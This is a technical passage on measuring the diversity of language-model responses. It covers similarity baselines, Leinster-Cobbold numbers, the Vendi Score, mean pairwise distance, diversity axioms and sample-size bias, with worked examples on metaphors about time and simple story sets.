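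The researchers measured the baseline in two ways, using responses from 43 of the original models that Jiang and colleagues gave them. For 50 prompts, they grouped the responses by their embeddings and compared responses in different groups. This is partly circular because the same embeddings produced both the groups and the similarities. So for 15 of the prompts, they had Claude Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic, read 100 responses and assign each to one core idea without using the embeddings.

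| Pairs of responses | Median cosine | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | not given | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different groups of embeddings | 0.723 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, different labelled ideas | 0.703 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, all pairs, as Jiang and colleagues report | not given | 81% | 61.2% |

The two methods nearly agree. If every pair had one of these median similarities, the maximum score would be 1.38 or 1.42, so 1.24 is much closer to the maximum than it first appeared. A cosine above 0.8 is weak evidence that two responses share an idea, since between a fifth and a third of the pairs with different ideas exceed it.

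Baselines ranged across prompts from 0.26 to 0.90 with the first method and from 0.33 to 0.81 with the second. The ceiling could therefore be 3.8 for one prompt and 1.1 for another, so an average over many prompts would mix different scales.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested how well cosine similarity distinguishes pairs that share an idea from pairs that don't. Given one pair of each kind, the pair with the shared idea had the higher cosine about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Rescaling the cosines can't correct these errors as long as higher cosines still get higher values, because it changes the spacing of the similarities but not their order.

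### What survives the stricter comparison

Some of the original effect remains. The last row of the table comes from an experiment with min-p sampling, which excludes tokens much less likely than the most likely one. Its developers presented it as a way to increase variety. Even with this method, all pairs taken together exceeded 0.8 between 1.9 and 3.1 times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that this difference is real. However, some excess would appear whenever any responses share an idea, because the set of all pairs includes pairs with the same idea. The ratios are also rough because the two sets of figures come from different selections of models and prompts.

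A comparison with people would show how much repetition is unusual, but neither side has one. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of responses through a crowdsourcing service but left it out of their results because they suspected that language models had written most of them. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Hatzel, 2026) does compare models with people, though on a different task, using prompts and human stories from an online writing forum and stories from ten language models. According to both human judges and three automatic methods, the models' stories were more similar to each other than the human stories were. This makes it more likely that the surviving effect reflects real narrowing, at least in fiction.

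The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* was a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 responses from 25 models in two dimensions and reported two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 responses to the same request from 15 mostly newer models. Two dimensions captured only about a third of the variation, so a plot could easily make the responses look simpler than they were. Schaeffer and colleagues then had Claude Fable 5 record what each response compared time to.

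A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. The effective number of metaphors at order 1 was 6.23 when different metaphors were treated as wholly dissimilar. But 132 responses listed several metaphors, and each one added to the count. Among the 617 responses that gave one metaphor, 85.1% used a river and the effective number was 1.86.

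The 2,150 responses to this prompt from the original models were even more concentrated, with a river in 90.2% of them and weaving in 3.3%. Their effective number was 7.11, but it fell to 2.05 when Schaeffer and colleagues left out one of the 43 models, which had answered with long lists. If one response can count as several items, an effective number can be misleading even when the labels are accurate.

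These labels contradict the description of two clusters, but not the broader claim that responses are repetitive. Two equally common metaphors would have an effective number of 2, higher than the 1.86 for responses that gave one metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so people might favor it too. They chose eleven other topics in advance, and time was one of the least varied of the twelve.

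The two groups also disagreed about remedies. Because min-p sampling had left most of the repetition in place, Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers needed to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that one sampling method's failure does not rule out others, and that the data from min-p's own developers do not show that it increases variety. They tried five new wordings of the metaphor prompt, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery.

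With the poet prompt, the effective number of dimensions used by the pooled embeddings rose from 43.7 to 120.2, but the effective number of labelled ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be due to chance. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the labeller could classify. But the labeller could not classify many more of the responses to the new wordings, so the evidence that the prompts produced more ideas is weak. Hatzel found that telling models what to avoid and raising the temperature did little to make their stories less alike.

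Another version of Jiang and colleagues' paper is more cautious than the passages Schaeffer and colleagues quote. It describes the two clusters as "two visually prominent regions" of a two-dimensional plot and says the comparison with random pairs is "not a matched baseline". It also presents training as one part of the solution, alongside sampling methods and other changes made when the model is used. This wording agrees with much of Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about interpretation, but the main similarity figures are the same ones they quote.

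### The same ten responses on different scales

The baseline matters even more for a loss stated as a percentage. In the earlier example, two models gave ten responses each. Model A covered five themes with two responses each. Eight of Model B's responses shared one theme, and the other two each had their own theme. The similarities were 0.9 within a theme and 0.2 between themes, but 0.95 and 0.7 would be more realistic for raw cosines.

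With these values, each of Model A's responses has an ordinariness of

$$\tfrac{1}{10}(1+0.95+8\times0.7)=0.755$$

so Model A scores $1/0.755=1.32$ at every order. For Model B, the ordinariness is 0.905 for the eight responses on the common theme and 0.73 for the two others. Its diversity at order 2 is

$$\frac{1}{0.8\times0.905+0.2\times0.73}=\frac{1}{0.87}=1.15$$

If Model B were Model A after post-training, the measured loss of diversity would be 13%. Few people would call that a collapse, even though four-fifths of the responses would now share a theme.

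Now suppose that 0.7 is the baseline similarity. A researcher can subtract it from each cosine and stretch the remaining range to fill the scale from 0 to 1:

$$Z_{ij}=\max\Bigl(0,\ \frac{\cos_{ij}-b}{1-b}\Bigr)$$

where $b$ is the baseline. This is the same as the straight-line conversion $1-d/d_{\max}$ with a cut-off at $d_{\max}=1-b$. The similarity between themes becomes 0, and the similarity within a theme becomes $0.25/0.3=0.83$. Model A now scores 5.45 and Model B scores 1.76, a loss of 68%. Model A scores slightly more than its five themes because the two responses on each theme still count as a little different.

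Other conversions of the same cosines give other losses.

| Conversion | Model A | Model B | Loss at order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 1.32 | 1.15 | 13% |
| Baseline of 0.6 | 2.58 | 1.48 | 43% |
| Baseline of 0.7 | 5.45 | 1.76 | 68% |
| $e^{-ud}$ with $u=5$ | 2.81 | 1.63 | 42% |
| $e^{-ud}$ with $u=10$ | 4.99 | 2.19 | 56% |
| $e^{-ud}$ with $u=20$ | 7.21 | 3.26 | 55% |
| $e^{-ud}$ with $u=100$ | 9.93 | 9.64 | 3% |

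A steeper curve does not always give a larger measured loss of diversity. At $u=100$, even paraphrases count as unrelated, so both models score nearly 10, as they would if we counted distinct strings. The measured loss is also small when $u$ is so low that all outputs count as alike.

Leinster and Cobbold argue that percentage changes in an effective number are meaningful, and the replication principle supports this. But the argument assumes that the similarities are already appropriate. Two researchers using the same responses, embeddings and order could correctly report losses of 13% and 68% because they scaled the similarities differently, so readers need to know the scale to interpret either percentage.

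### Rankings are sturdier than ratios

Every row of the table agrees that Model A is more diverse than Model B. At order 2 there is a reason for some of this stability. If no cosine falls below the baseline, rescaling turns an effective number $D$ into

$$D' = \frac{1-b}{1/D-b}$$

which rises whenever $D$ rises. Subtracting one baseline from all the similarities therefore can't change which collection is more diverse at order 2, although it can greatly change the ratio between them.

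Ecologists have seen similar behaviour in real data from 103 vegetation plots, which ranged from sandy grassland to wetland and contained 239 plant species. They compared the species on four traits, such as height and leaf size, and calculated Leinster-Cobbold numbers with several similarity matrices. When similarity was 1 minus distance, the diversity of every plot was close to 1, reaching at most about 1.2, and the order $q$ made almost no difference.

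This happened because the distance measure divided each trait by its full range. The species ranged from tiny to very tall, so most pairs looked close together. The exponential conversion with $u=10$ raised the highest values to about 3. A modified version that falls to exactly 0 at a distance of 0.1 raised them to about 10 and made the order matter again. Yet the ranking of the plots hardly changed from one matrix to another.

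The metaphors collected by Schaeffer and colleagues show the same contrast between rankings and ratios. They report the average dissimilarity of all 750 responses on each of twelve topics. Converted to effective numbers of order 2, these averages give 1.40 for metaphors about change and 1.67 for nature, only 19% more. Their labels for samples of the same responses give 1.57 effective ideas for change and 4.90 for nature, about three times as many. The label-based figures are of order 1, so the comparison isn't exact, but the difference in order alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Across all twelve topics, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.69.

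Rankings can still change when a conversion is nonlinear or truncates the scale. Suppose Model E gives ten loosely related responses, with a cosine of 0.8 between every pair. Model F gives two groups of five, with cosines of 0.98 within each group and 0.6 between the groups.

| Conversion | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| Baseline of 0.7 | 2.50 | 2.11 |

Model F is more diverse by raw cosine because its two groups are far apart. With a baseline of 0.7, similarities of 0.6 and 0.7 both become 0, so the extra distance between Model F's groups no longer raises its diversity, while the small differences among Model E's responses count for more. This could matter in a study of post-training if one stage merged separate ideas and another made the wording of each idea more uniform. A stable ranking of grassland plots therefore doesn't mean that a ranking of models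 will also be stable.

### Setting the scale for a study

Calibration should begin with pairs of responses that express different ideas. To find them, a researcher can pool the responses of all the models in the study, hide which model wrote each one, and ask people whether two responses express the same idea. The median cosine of the pairs they judge different is a reasonable baseline. The judges need a clear rule for what counts as a different idea, because a finer rule moves some close pairs into the "different" group and raises the baseline.

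All the models should share the same baseline for a given prompt. If each model had its own, a model that had narrowed to a few closely related ideas would get a high baseline, and rescaling would hide much of its lost diversity. A badly collapsed model may also produce too few pairs with different ideas to measure a baseline, so the pairs would have to come from other models or from people. Using pairs written by people would also help because a baseline drawn only from models may include habits of style that they share, and subtracting it would remove part of the uniformity that the study is meant to detect.

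Different prompts usually need different baselines. The metaphors about nature had an average similarity of 0.60, so a baseline of 0.7 borrowed from other prompts would treat many of them as completely unrelated. If there are too many prompts to calibrate each one separately, the researcher could group prompts of the same type and check a few from each group.

Using the median as the baseline is a compromise, since half the pairs with different ideas have cosines above it. With a baseline of 0.7, two different ideas with a cosine of 0.8 still get a similarity of 0.33. A higher baseline would give more of these pairs a similarity of 0, but it would also exaggerate the differences between paraphrases. The researcher can correct for that by setting the top of the scale too, using pairs that people judge to express the same idea. If such pairs typically have a cosine of 0.95, the researcher can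 give any cosine of 0.95 or above a similarity of 1. Model A would then score exactly 5 and Model B would score 1.52, the same as their Hill numbers with themes as species.

Better embeddings may reduce the need for rescaling. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), cited by Schaeffer and colleagues, found that a few dimensions can dominate the cosine similarity of embeddings, and that standardising all dimensions improves agreement with human judgements. Any such change alters the baseline, so it has to be made before calibration.

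Before calculating diversity, the researcher should plot a histogram of the similarities between different responses. If nearly all are close to 1, the effective number will also be close to 1 at every order, whatever the model produced. If nearly all are close to 0, the effective number will be close to a count of distinct strings. Two separate peaks would suggest a natural gap between paraphrases and different ideas. If there is a single broad peak, any cut-off will separate pairs that are almost equally similar, so the result will depend heavily on the cut-off chosen.

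An outside measure can help in choosing between scales, but it may not settle the choice. In the grassland test, plots that differed more in productivity were expected to differ more in their plants' traits. At order 0, the conversion with a cut-off matched this pattern better than the straight-line one (correlations of 0.51 and 0.31), but at order 2 the straight-line conversion matched it better (0.30, against 0.17 for the cut-off).

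A study should therefore report several scalings. Leinster and Cobbold recommend plotting diversity against both $q$ and $u$, which shows whether a conclusion depends on either choice. A shorter report could give the result for raw cosines, for the calibrated baseline, and for baselines slightly above and below it. It is best to fix these values before comparing the models, since someone who chose a baseline afterwards could make the loss between Models A and B look like 13%, 43% or 68%.

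## The Vendi Score and mean pairwise distance

Studies of text rarely report a Leinster-Cobbold number. Those that use embeddings most often report the mean pairwise distance between responses. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2023) introduced a newer measure of the same name, which is an effective number. Both measures use the same similarity matrix as the Leinster-Cobbold formula. If samples are the same size, mean pairwise distance ranks them the same way as the order-2 Leinster-Cobbold number. The Vendi Score can rank them differently, and it can be many times larger than the order-2 number for the same responses.

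### Mean pairwise distance

To calculate this measure, one subtracts the similarity of each pair of different responses from 1 and averages the results. For $n$ responses, the average is

$$m = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}(1-Z_{ij})$$

Rao's $Q$ is nearly the same average, but it also pairs each response with itself, at a distance of 0, so $Q = \frac{n-1}{n}\,m$. Jost's conversion, $D_2^Z = 1/(1-Q)$, then gives

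$$D_2^Z = \frac{n}{n-(n-1)m}$$

For a fixed $n$, the right-hand side increases with $m$, so either number determines the other. In the running example, Model A spreads ten responses evenly over five themes, while eight of Model B's ten share one theme. Similarities are 0.9 within a theme and 0.2 between themes. The mean pairwise distances are 0.72 for Model A and 0.36 for Model B, which convert to effective numbers of 2.86 and 1.49, as before.

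The two measures can give different rankings if the samples differ in size, or if a study sets negative cosines to 0 for only one measure. Otherwise the choice between them is only about units, and the effective number's units are better for the same reasons that apply to Rao's $Q$.

### Eigenvalues as independent directions

The Vendi Score is easiest to picture with embeddings. Each response is an arrow of length 1, and all the arrows start from the same point. The first direction is the one on which the arrows' shadows have the largest average squared length, and that average is the direction's share of the total. Each later direction is chosen the same way from those at right angles to all the earlier ones, until the arrows cast no shadow on any remaining direction. The shares add up to 1 because every arrow has a squared length of 1.

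These shares are the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_n$ of the matrix $K/n$, where $K$ is the table of similarities between the $n$ responses. The Vendi Score treats them as if they were the relative abundances of species and takes the exponential of their Shannon entropy:

$$V_1 = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Bigr)$$

For two responses with a similarity of 0.5, the direction midway between the arrows gets a share of $(1+0.5)/2 = 0.75$, and the direction in which they differ gets the other 0.25. The Vendi Score is 1.75, whereas the Leinster-Cobbold number is 1.33. Both measures give 1 for two identical responses and 2 for two responses with a similarity of 0.

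*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* extends this to every order $q$ by putting the eigenvalues into Hill's formula:

$$V_q = \Bigl(\sum_{i:\,\lambda_i>0} \lambda_i^{\,q}\Bigr)^{1/(1-q)}$$

Order 0 counts the directions with any share, and order infinity is 1 divided by the largest share. The paper also proves that if responses fall into groups, with a similarity of 1 inside each group and 0 between groups, the non-zero eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the sample. The Vendi Score and the Leinster-Cobbold number then both equal the Hill number of the groups. The two families of measures therefore differ only when some responses are partially similar.

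The Vendi Score also places a stricter condition on the similarity matrix, which must be symmetric and have no negative eigenvalues. Raw cosine similarities always meet this condition, but some reasonable-looking matrices do not. One is the matrix from the earlier example, where a hedge has a similarity of 1 to both "yes" and "no", but "yes" and "no" have a similarity of 0 to each other.

Subtracting a baseline can cause the same trouble. Suppose three responses have cosines of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.805. With a baseline of 0.7, these become 0.83, 0.83 and 0.35, and one eigenvalue turns slightly negative, which leaves the entropy undefined. The exponential conversion $e^{-ud}$, where $d$ is 1 minus the cosine, never produces negative eigenvalues. Anyone who calibrates the scale should check the eigenvalues before calculating a Vendi Score.

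### An exact link at order 2

At order 2, the Vendi Score is 1 divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Two facts from linear algebra turn this sum into something simpler. Squaring a matrix squares its eigenvalues, and the eigenvalues of any matrix add up to its trace, the sum of the entries on its diagonal. Writing $M$ for $K/n$, we get

$$\sum_i \lambda_i^2 = \operatorname{tr}(M^2) = \sum_{i,j} M_{ij}M_{ji} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2$$

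where the last step uses the symmetry of $K$. Therefore

$$V_2 = \frac{n^2}{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2} \qquad\text{whereas}\qquad D_2^Z = \frac{n^2}{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}}$$

The order-2 Vendi Score is the order-2 Leinster-Cobbold number with every similarity squared. Squaring leaves 0 and 1 unchanged but lowers everything in between, so 0.9 becomes 0.81 and 0.2 becomes 0.04. $V_2$ is therefore never lower than $D_2^Z$ as long as no similarity is negative.

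The formula for $V_2$ needs no eigenvalues, so it takes much less computation for large samples. Ospanov and Farnia (2024), in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, credit this version to Jalali and colleagues, who called it the RKE (Rényi Kernel Entropy) score. A decade before the Vendi Score, *Information Theoretic Learning with Infinitely Divisible Kernels* (2013) reported a similar link for similarities that follow a bell-shaped curve.

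When distance $d$ is converted to similarity as $e^{-ud}$, squaring the similarity gives $e^{-2ud}$. An order-2 Vendi Score with $u=5$ therefore equals an order-2 Leinster-Cobbold number with $u=10$. Two studies that report different measures may differ only in how steeply their similarity falls with distance.

The link holds only at order 2. With squared similarities, Model A's Leinster-Cobbold number is 4.69 at every order because all its responses are equally ordinary, but its Vendi Score falls from 10 at order 0 to 2.86 at order infinity.

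The relation is looser at order infinity. If no similarity is negative, the largest eigenvalue of $K/n$ lies between the average and maximum ordinariness of the responses. The order-infinity Vendi Score therefore lies between the Leinster-Cobbold numbers of order infinity and order 2.

### How far the two measures differ

For Model A, the first direction represents what all ten responses have in common and accounts for 35% of the total. Four more directions separate the five themes and account for 15% each. The last five separate the two responses within each pair and account for 1% each. For Model B, a single direction accounts for 74% of the total.

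| | $q=0$ | $q=1$ | $q=2$ | $q=\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, Vendi | 10 | 5.67 | 4.69 | 2.86 |
| Model B, Vendi | 10 | 2.69 | 1.76 | 1.35 |
| Model A, Leinster-Cobbold | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Model B, Leinster-Cobbold | 1.75 | 1.59 | 1.49 | 1.30 |

If Model B were Model A after post-training, the loss of diversity at order 1 would be 53% by the Vendi Score and 44% by the Leinster-Cobbold number. At order 2, the losses would be 62% and 48%.

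At order 0, the Vendi Score shows no loss of diversity. Every response differs slightly from the others, so each adds its own direction, and the score is no more informative than a count of distinct strings. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring the diversity of image generators, because low orders are more sensitive to rare items. This looks like bad advice for text. At order 0.1, Model A scores 9.19 and Model B 8.64, a loss of only 6%, because small differences in wording add so much to both scores.

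The gap can be far larger in big samples. Friedman and Dieng compared eight programs that generate molecules, using 2,500 molecules from each. The output of one, a hidden Markov model, had an average dissimilarity of 0.871, which was among the highest of the eight and above the 0.855 of the real molecules in the training data. Its Vendi Score was 250.9, the lowest of the eight, compared with 403.9 for the real molecules. When they inspected its output, they found clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules.

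Their average includes each molecule's pairing with itself, so it is Rao's $Q$, and it converts to order-2 Leinster-Cobbold numbers of 7.8 for the hidden Markov model and 6.9 for the real molecules. The Vendi Score ranks the real molecules as more diverse, and its value for them is nearly sixty times the order-2 number. The Vendi Score's ranking seems right here, because a few hundred near-duplicates hardly change an average over millions of pairs, most of which are dissimilar anyway.

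Nielsen, Pasarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology*, found a similar weakness in mean pairwise distance when they simulated virus sequences. They created five groups a fixed distance apart and let the members of each group drift apart. The order-1 Vendi Score rose steadily, while the average number of differences between pairs of sequences gave only a weak and noisy signal.

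In another simulation, copies of a single sequence gradually took over a varied population of 100, much as one response takes over in a collapsing model. As the copies spread, the mean pairwise distance sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Vendi scores of very low order fell consistently, even when the copies could mutate. Whether this would carry over to paraphrases depends on how far apart their embeddings are, as the ten-response example shows.

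### Why the Vendi Score can grow with the sample

When every pair of responses has the same similarity $c$, the Leinster-Cobbold number can't exceed $1/c$. The Vendi Score of order 1 has no such ceiling. It is computed from the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix divided by the number of responses. For ten responses with pairwise similarities of 0.7, the largest eigenvalue is 0.73 and the other nine are 0.03 each.

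| Responses, all 0.7 similar | Leinster-Cobbold, any order | Vendi, order 1 | Vendi, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.37 | 3.24 | 1.85 |
| 50 | 1.42 | 5.75 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.43 | 14.6 | 2.04 |

Each new response is equally similar to all the others but also has a component they lack, which adds a direction. The common direction keeps about 70% of the total however many responses there are. The remaining 30% is divided equally among a growing number of other directions, and at order 1 the score keeps growing. At order 2, squaring makes the small shares contribute very little, so the score levels off at $1/0.7^2 = 2.04$. The score has a similar ceiling at every order above 1.

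The better behaviour depends on what the 0.7 means. If it is the baseline similarity between responses with different ideas, a thousand such responses may well contain a thousand ideas, and 14.6 is less misleading than 1.43. The Vendi Score has partly separated the shared topic from the rest without any calibration. But small differences in wording raise the score just as small differences in ideas do. Ten paraphrases with pairwise similarities of 0.9 score 1.65, and a thousand score 2.76, although a reader would find only one idea in each sample.

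With embeddings, the score eventually stops growing, because a 384-dimensional embedding has at most 384 independent directions. Ospanov and Farnia found that the order-1 score for a large set of photographs had almost levelled off by 5,000 images with cosine similarity on 768-dimensional embeddings. With a bell-shaped similarity function, which has no limit on the number of directions, the score was still rising quickly at 20,000 images. The order-2 score had nearly levelled off by 10,000 in both cases. Few studies of language models draw thousands of responses to one prompt, so order-1 scores from samples of different sizes are hard to compare. Nielsen and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating every score on subsets of 100 sequences.

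### Three stories that score less than two

Friedman and Dieng object that average similarity and the Leinster-Cobbold number both ignore correlations between features. In the earlier story example, the hero is a fox or a robot who either gets lost or steals a pie. Here, the hero and the plot each count for half of the similarity. Hero and plot are correlated if a model writes only about lost foxes and thieving robots, but not if it writes all four combinations equally often.

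| Stories, in equal numbers | Leinster-Cobbold, order 2 | Vendi, order 1 | Vendi, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost fox, thieving robot | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Lost fox, thieving fox, thieving robot | 1.80 | 2.49 | 2.25 |
| All four combinations | 2 | 2.83 | 2.67 |

The Leinster-Cobbold number does not rise when the two extra kinds of story are added, and it falls when only one of them is. The middle row has the same similarities as three points at 0, 0.5 and 1 on a line, with similarity equal to 1 minus distance and the thieving fox at 0.5. Its similarity to each of the other two is 0.5, which raises the average similarity of two random stories from 0.5 to 0.56.

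Mean pairwise distance falls too, since it ranks samples of the same size the same way the score does. Changing the order does not help either. The three stories score 1.83 at order 0 and 1.5 at order infinity, while the two extremes alone score 2 at every order.

Ecologists knew of this behaviour before anyone applied the measure to text. Pavoine and Bonsall (2009), in *Biological diversity*, showed that Rao's $Q$ can reach its maximum when some categories are missing. Leinster defends the result. He argues that people who expect maximum diversity to include every species are assuming that the distinction between species is very valuable, and that a user who believes this should choose low similarities between species.

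That reply partly works for the stories. If similarity were $e^{-2d}$ instead of $1-d$, the three stories would score 1.90 and the two extremes 1.76. Squaring the similarities also puts the three ahead (last column of the table), so the scale is at least partly at fault. But someone who chose 0.5 because the stories share one feature out of two would not expect a third story to lower the score. The order-2 number measures how far apart two random responses are on average, which is useful for studying polarisation, but a person asking for plot ideas would rather have the third story.

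### What the axioms rule out

In *Measuring Diversity: Axioms and Challenges*, Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2025) treat problems like this one systematically. They propose three properties that any measure should have for a fixed number of items:

- **Monotonicity.** Increasing any distance, with the others fixed, increases diversity.
- **Uniqueness.** Replacing a duplicate with an item unlike any already present increases diversity.
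- **Continuity.** Diversity changes smoothly with the distances, without jumps.

None of the existing measures they examined has all three. Their verdicts on the measures discussed here are as follows.

| Measure | Monotonicity | Uniqueness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | yes | no | yes |
| Leinster-Cobbold number | yes | no | yes |
| Vendi Score, order 1 | no | no | yes |
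| Vendi Score, order 2 | yes | no | yes |

The stories show why the first two fail uniqueness. If a model writes six stories about lost foxes and six about thieving robots, the order-2 Leinster-Cobbold number is 2. Replacing one of the lost-fox stories with one about a thieving fox lowers it to 1.97. Mironov and Prokhorenkova give a two-dimensional example for mean pairwise distance. The average distance between 16 points in a square is greatest, at 0.91, when four points sit on each corner. Points spread over the whole square average 0.71. For the Leinster-Cobbold number, they found a set of three points for which a duplicate raised diversity at every order they tried, from 0 to 100.

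The Vendi Score does better on the stories, where the same change raises it from 2 to 2.28, but it fails uniqueness elsewhere. For three closely spaced points on a circle, the score rises from about 1.19 to 1.23 when the middle point becomes a copy of one of its neighbours.

Their example against the Vendi Score's monotonicity relies on a negative cosine. They place three points on a circle and move one further from the other two. This makes one cosine more negative, and the score falls from 1.941 to 1.916. The order-2 score squares the cosines, so it treats $-0.5$ the same as $0.5$ and also falls, from 1.89 to 1.84. The "yes" in the table therefore holds only when no similarity is negative.

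The order-1 score can fail even then. Suppose the similarity between the stories about the lost fox and the thieving robot is 0.1 instead of 0. The three stories are now more alike, yet the Vendi Score rises from 2.49 to 2.51. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* lists monotonicity among the axioms of the Hill numbers, so it is wrong to claim that the whole Vendi family satisfies the same axioms. The effect is small here, but a higher order-1 score does not always mean that responses are less similar.

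Uniqueness seems the wrong requirement for a measure of diversity collapse. Mironov and Prokhorenkova think of diversity as coverage, meaning how much of the space of possible outputs a collection reaches. They prove that if a measure satisfies both uniqueness and continuity, its score cannot depend on which items have duplicates. Suppose a model gives 100 responses, 98 of them comparing time to a river, one to a thief and one to a weaver, with no variation within each kind. A measure with both properties must give this collection the same score as a nearly even split among the three metaphors, which would hide the collapse. Any measure that depends on evenness must therefore violate uniqueness or continuity.

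They construct two measures with all three properties, but both are too slow to compute except for small collections. Monotonicity is easier to accept as a requirement, and the Leinster-Cobbold number does better on it than the order-1 Vendi Score.

### A benchmark of 21 measures

In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested how 21 measures behave on real embeddings, which axioms can't show. Their benchmark, EmbDivBench, varies three components of diversity one at a time: variety (the number of groups), balance (how evenly items divide among them) and disparity (how different the groups are).

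Half of the benchmark uses simulated points in clusters, and the other half uses sentences from Wikipedia, grouped by article topic. Every dataset has 10,000 items. To increase variety, for example, Su and colleagues raised the number of topics from 10 to 50 in five steps. To increase disparity, they kept 50 topics but drew them from less and less related fields. They checked whether each measure ranked the five datasets correctly without using the topic labels. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ordering.

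On the simulated points, six measures scored at least 0.9 on all three components with little variation between runs, but no measure did so on Wikipedia sentences. Graph Entropy had the highest average there, 0.88, and the order-1 Vendi Score reached 0.77. Mean pairwise distance scored about half as high on the sentences as on the simulated points, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. Disparity was the hardest component on both kinds of data. In a sample of 750 sentences, 17.9% did not support their assigned topic, but this labeling error rate varied little between the datasets in a series.

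Mean pairwise distance may have performed poorly because it changes little once there are many topics. With $k$ equally common and wholly dissimilar topics, the average similarity is about $1/k$, so going from 40 topics to 50 raises the mean pairwise distance only from 0.975 to 0.98. Chance differences in how closely the chosen topics are related can easily outweigh that increase.

Su and colleagues surveyed the Leinster-Cobbold number but did not test it, along with nine other measures. Its order-2 results can still be inferred from the ones they report, because the benchmark scores only rankings and every dataset has the same size, but the other orders remain untested. With raw cosines, the order-2 number would rank the datasets exactly as mean pairwise distance did, and so would do just as badly. With squared cosines, it is the order-2 Vendi Score, which they did test and which beat mean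 pairwise distance on all three components in both halves. Changing the similarity scale is therefore enough to improve the result.

The results also depended on the embedding. Su and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia tests with two larger embedding models, Qwen3 and E5. Mean pairwise distance was weak on variety and balance with the original embedding, reasonable on both with Qwen3, and strong on balance but weak on variety with E5. Graph Entropy's correlation for disparity fell from 0.80 to 0.50 with Qwen3. As expected, an embedding trained to detect writing style could not capture differences in topic.

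These tests do not closely match the problem of diversity collapse. Ten thousand sentences on dozens of topics are much more varied than 16 or 50 responses to one prompt. A score that ranks sets correctly by variety may also still fall by half when the variety has not.

Graph Entropy has a more serious drawback, which is that it depends only on the relative sizes of the distances between responses. It divides each response's distances to the others by their sum, takes the Shannon entropy of the resulting shares, and adds up the entropies for all the responses. If post-training made every distance ten times smaller, the score would not change. Model A scores 21.3 and Model B 17.9, which is the right order. But if all ten responses moved to one theme, with similarities of 0.9, all the distances would be equal and the score would rise to 22.0, the maximum for ten responses. Su and colleagues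 recommend the order-1 Vendi Score as their second choice when no single component is of interest, but it should be the first choice for measuring collapse.

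## Sampling responses and estimating the number

Researchers estimate a model's effective number from a sample of its responses, because nobody can list every response it might give. Small samples usually give estimates that are too low, and the error is largest for the most diverse models. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version therefore tends to understate the collapse in diversity unless researchers correct for this error.

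### What a small sample misses

Under the usual calculation, the effective number of $n$ responses can't exceed $n$, however varied the model is. Samples also miss rare kinds of response. If a kind of response has probability $p$, the chance that it never appears in $n$ draws is $(1-p)^n$. A sample of 16 has a 44% chance of missing a kind that makes up 5% of the model's output, and an 85% chance of missing one that makes up 1%.

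Missing rare answers from a sample affects the estimate most at low orders. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and divides the rest equally among 100 others, all completely dissimilar. Its true diversity is 101 at order 0 and 1.23 at order 2. A sample of 16 would contain 2.6 different answers on average, and a sample of 1,000 only about 64. At order 2, the sample of 16 would give an estimate of about 1.22. A missing answer affects the estimate less if it closely resembles one in the sample, but order 0 is still a poor choice for small samples.

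### The bias at order 2

Order 2 has a different problem, which is easy to correct. Let $m$ be the average similarity of two independent responses from the model, so that the true diversity is $D = 1/m$. The usual estimate averages all $n^2$ entries of the similarity matrix. Of these, $n$ compare a response with itself and equal 1. The other $n(n-1)$ compare separate draws and equal $m$ on average. The expected mean similarity is therefore

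$$\frac{n + n(n-1)m}{n^2} = \frac1n + \Bigl(1-\frac1n\Bigr)m$$

and the reported diversity is roughly $nD/(D+n-1)$. The table applies this to a base model with a true diversity of 10 and a post-trained model with a true diversity of 2.

| Responses | Base model | Post-trained model | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.26 | 1.82 | 65% |
| 16 | 6.40 | 1.88 | 71% |
| 50 | 8.47 | 1.96 | 77% |
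| 200 | 9.57 | 1.99 | 79% |
| True value | 10 | 2 | 80% |

The $1/n$ from the self-comparisons is small relative to the post-trained model's true mean similarity of 0.5 but large relative to the base model's 0.1, so it lowers the base model's estimated effective number far more. At higher diversities, the estimate barely rises as diversity increases. With 16 responses, the estimate is about 12.3 for a model with 50 equally common, wholly dissimilar answers and about 15.5 for a model with 500.

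The correction is to average over pairs of separate draws only:

$$\hat D_2 = \frac{n(n-1)}{\sum_{i\neq j} Z_{ij}}$$

If a paper gives only the uncorrected number $D$ and the sample size $n$, a reader can calculate the corrected number as $(n-1)D/(n-D)$. For example, *One Tool, One Taste?* (Boussioux, Zhao and Cho, 2026) reports roughly a dozen effective designs among 73 websites that students built with an AI tool. If that figure includes each site's similarity to itself, the corrected number is about 14. Two draws that produce the same string still count as a pair, with a similarity of 1, because removing duplicates would discard evidence of collapse.

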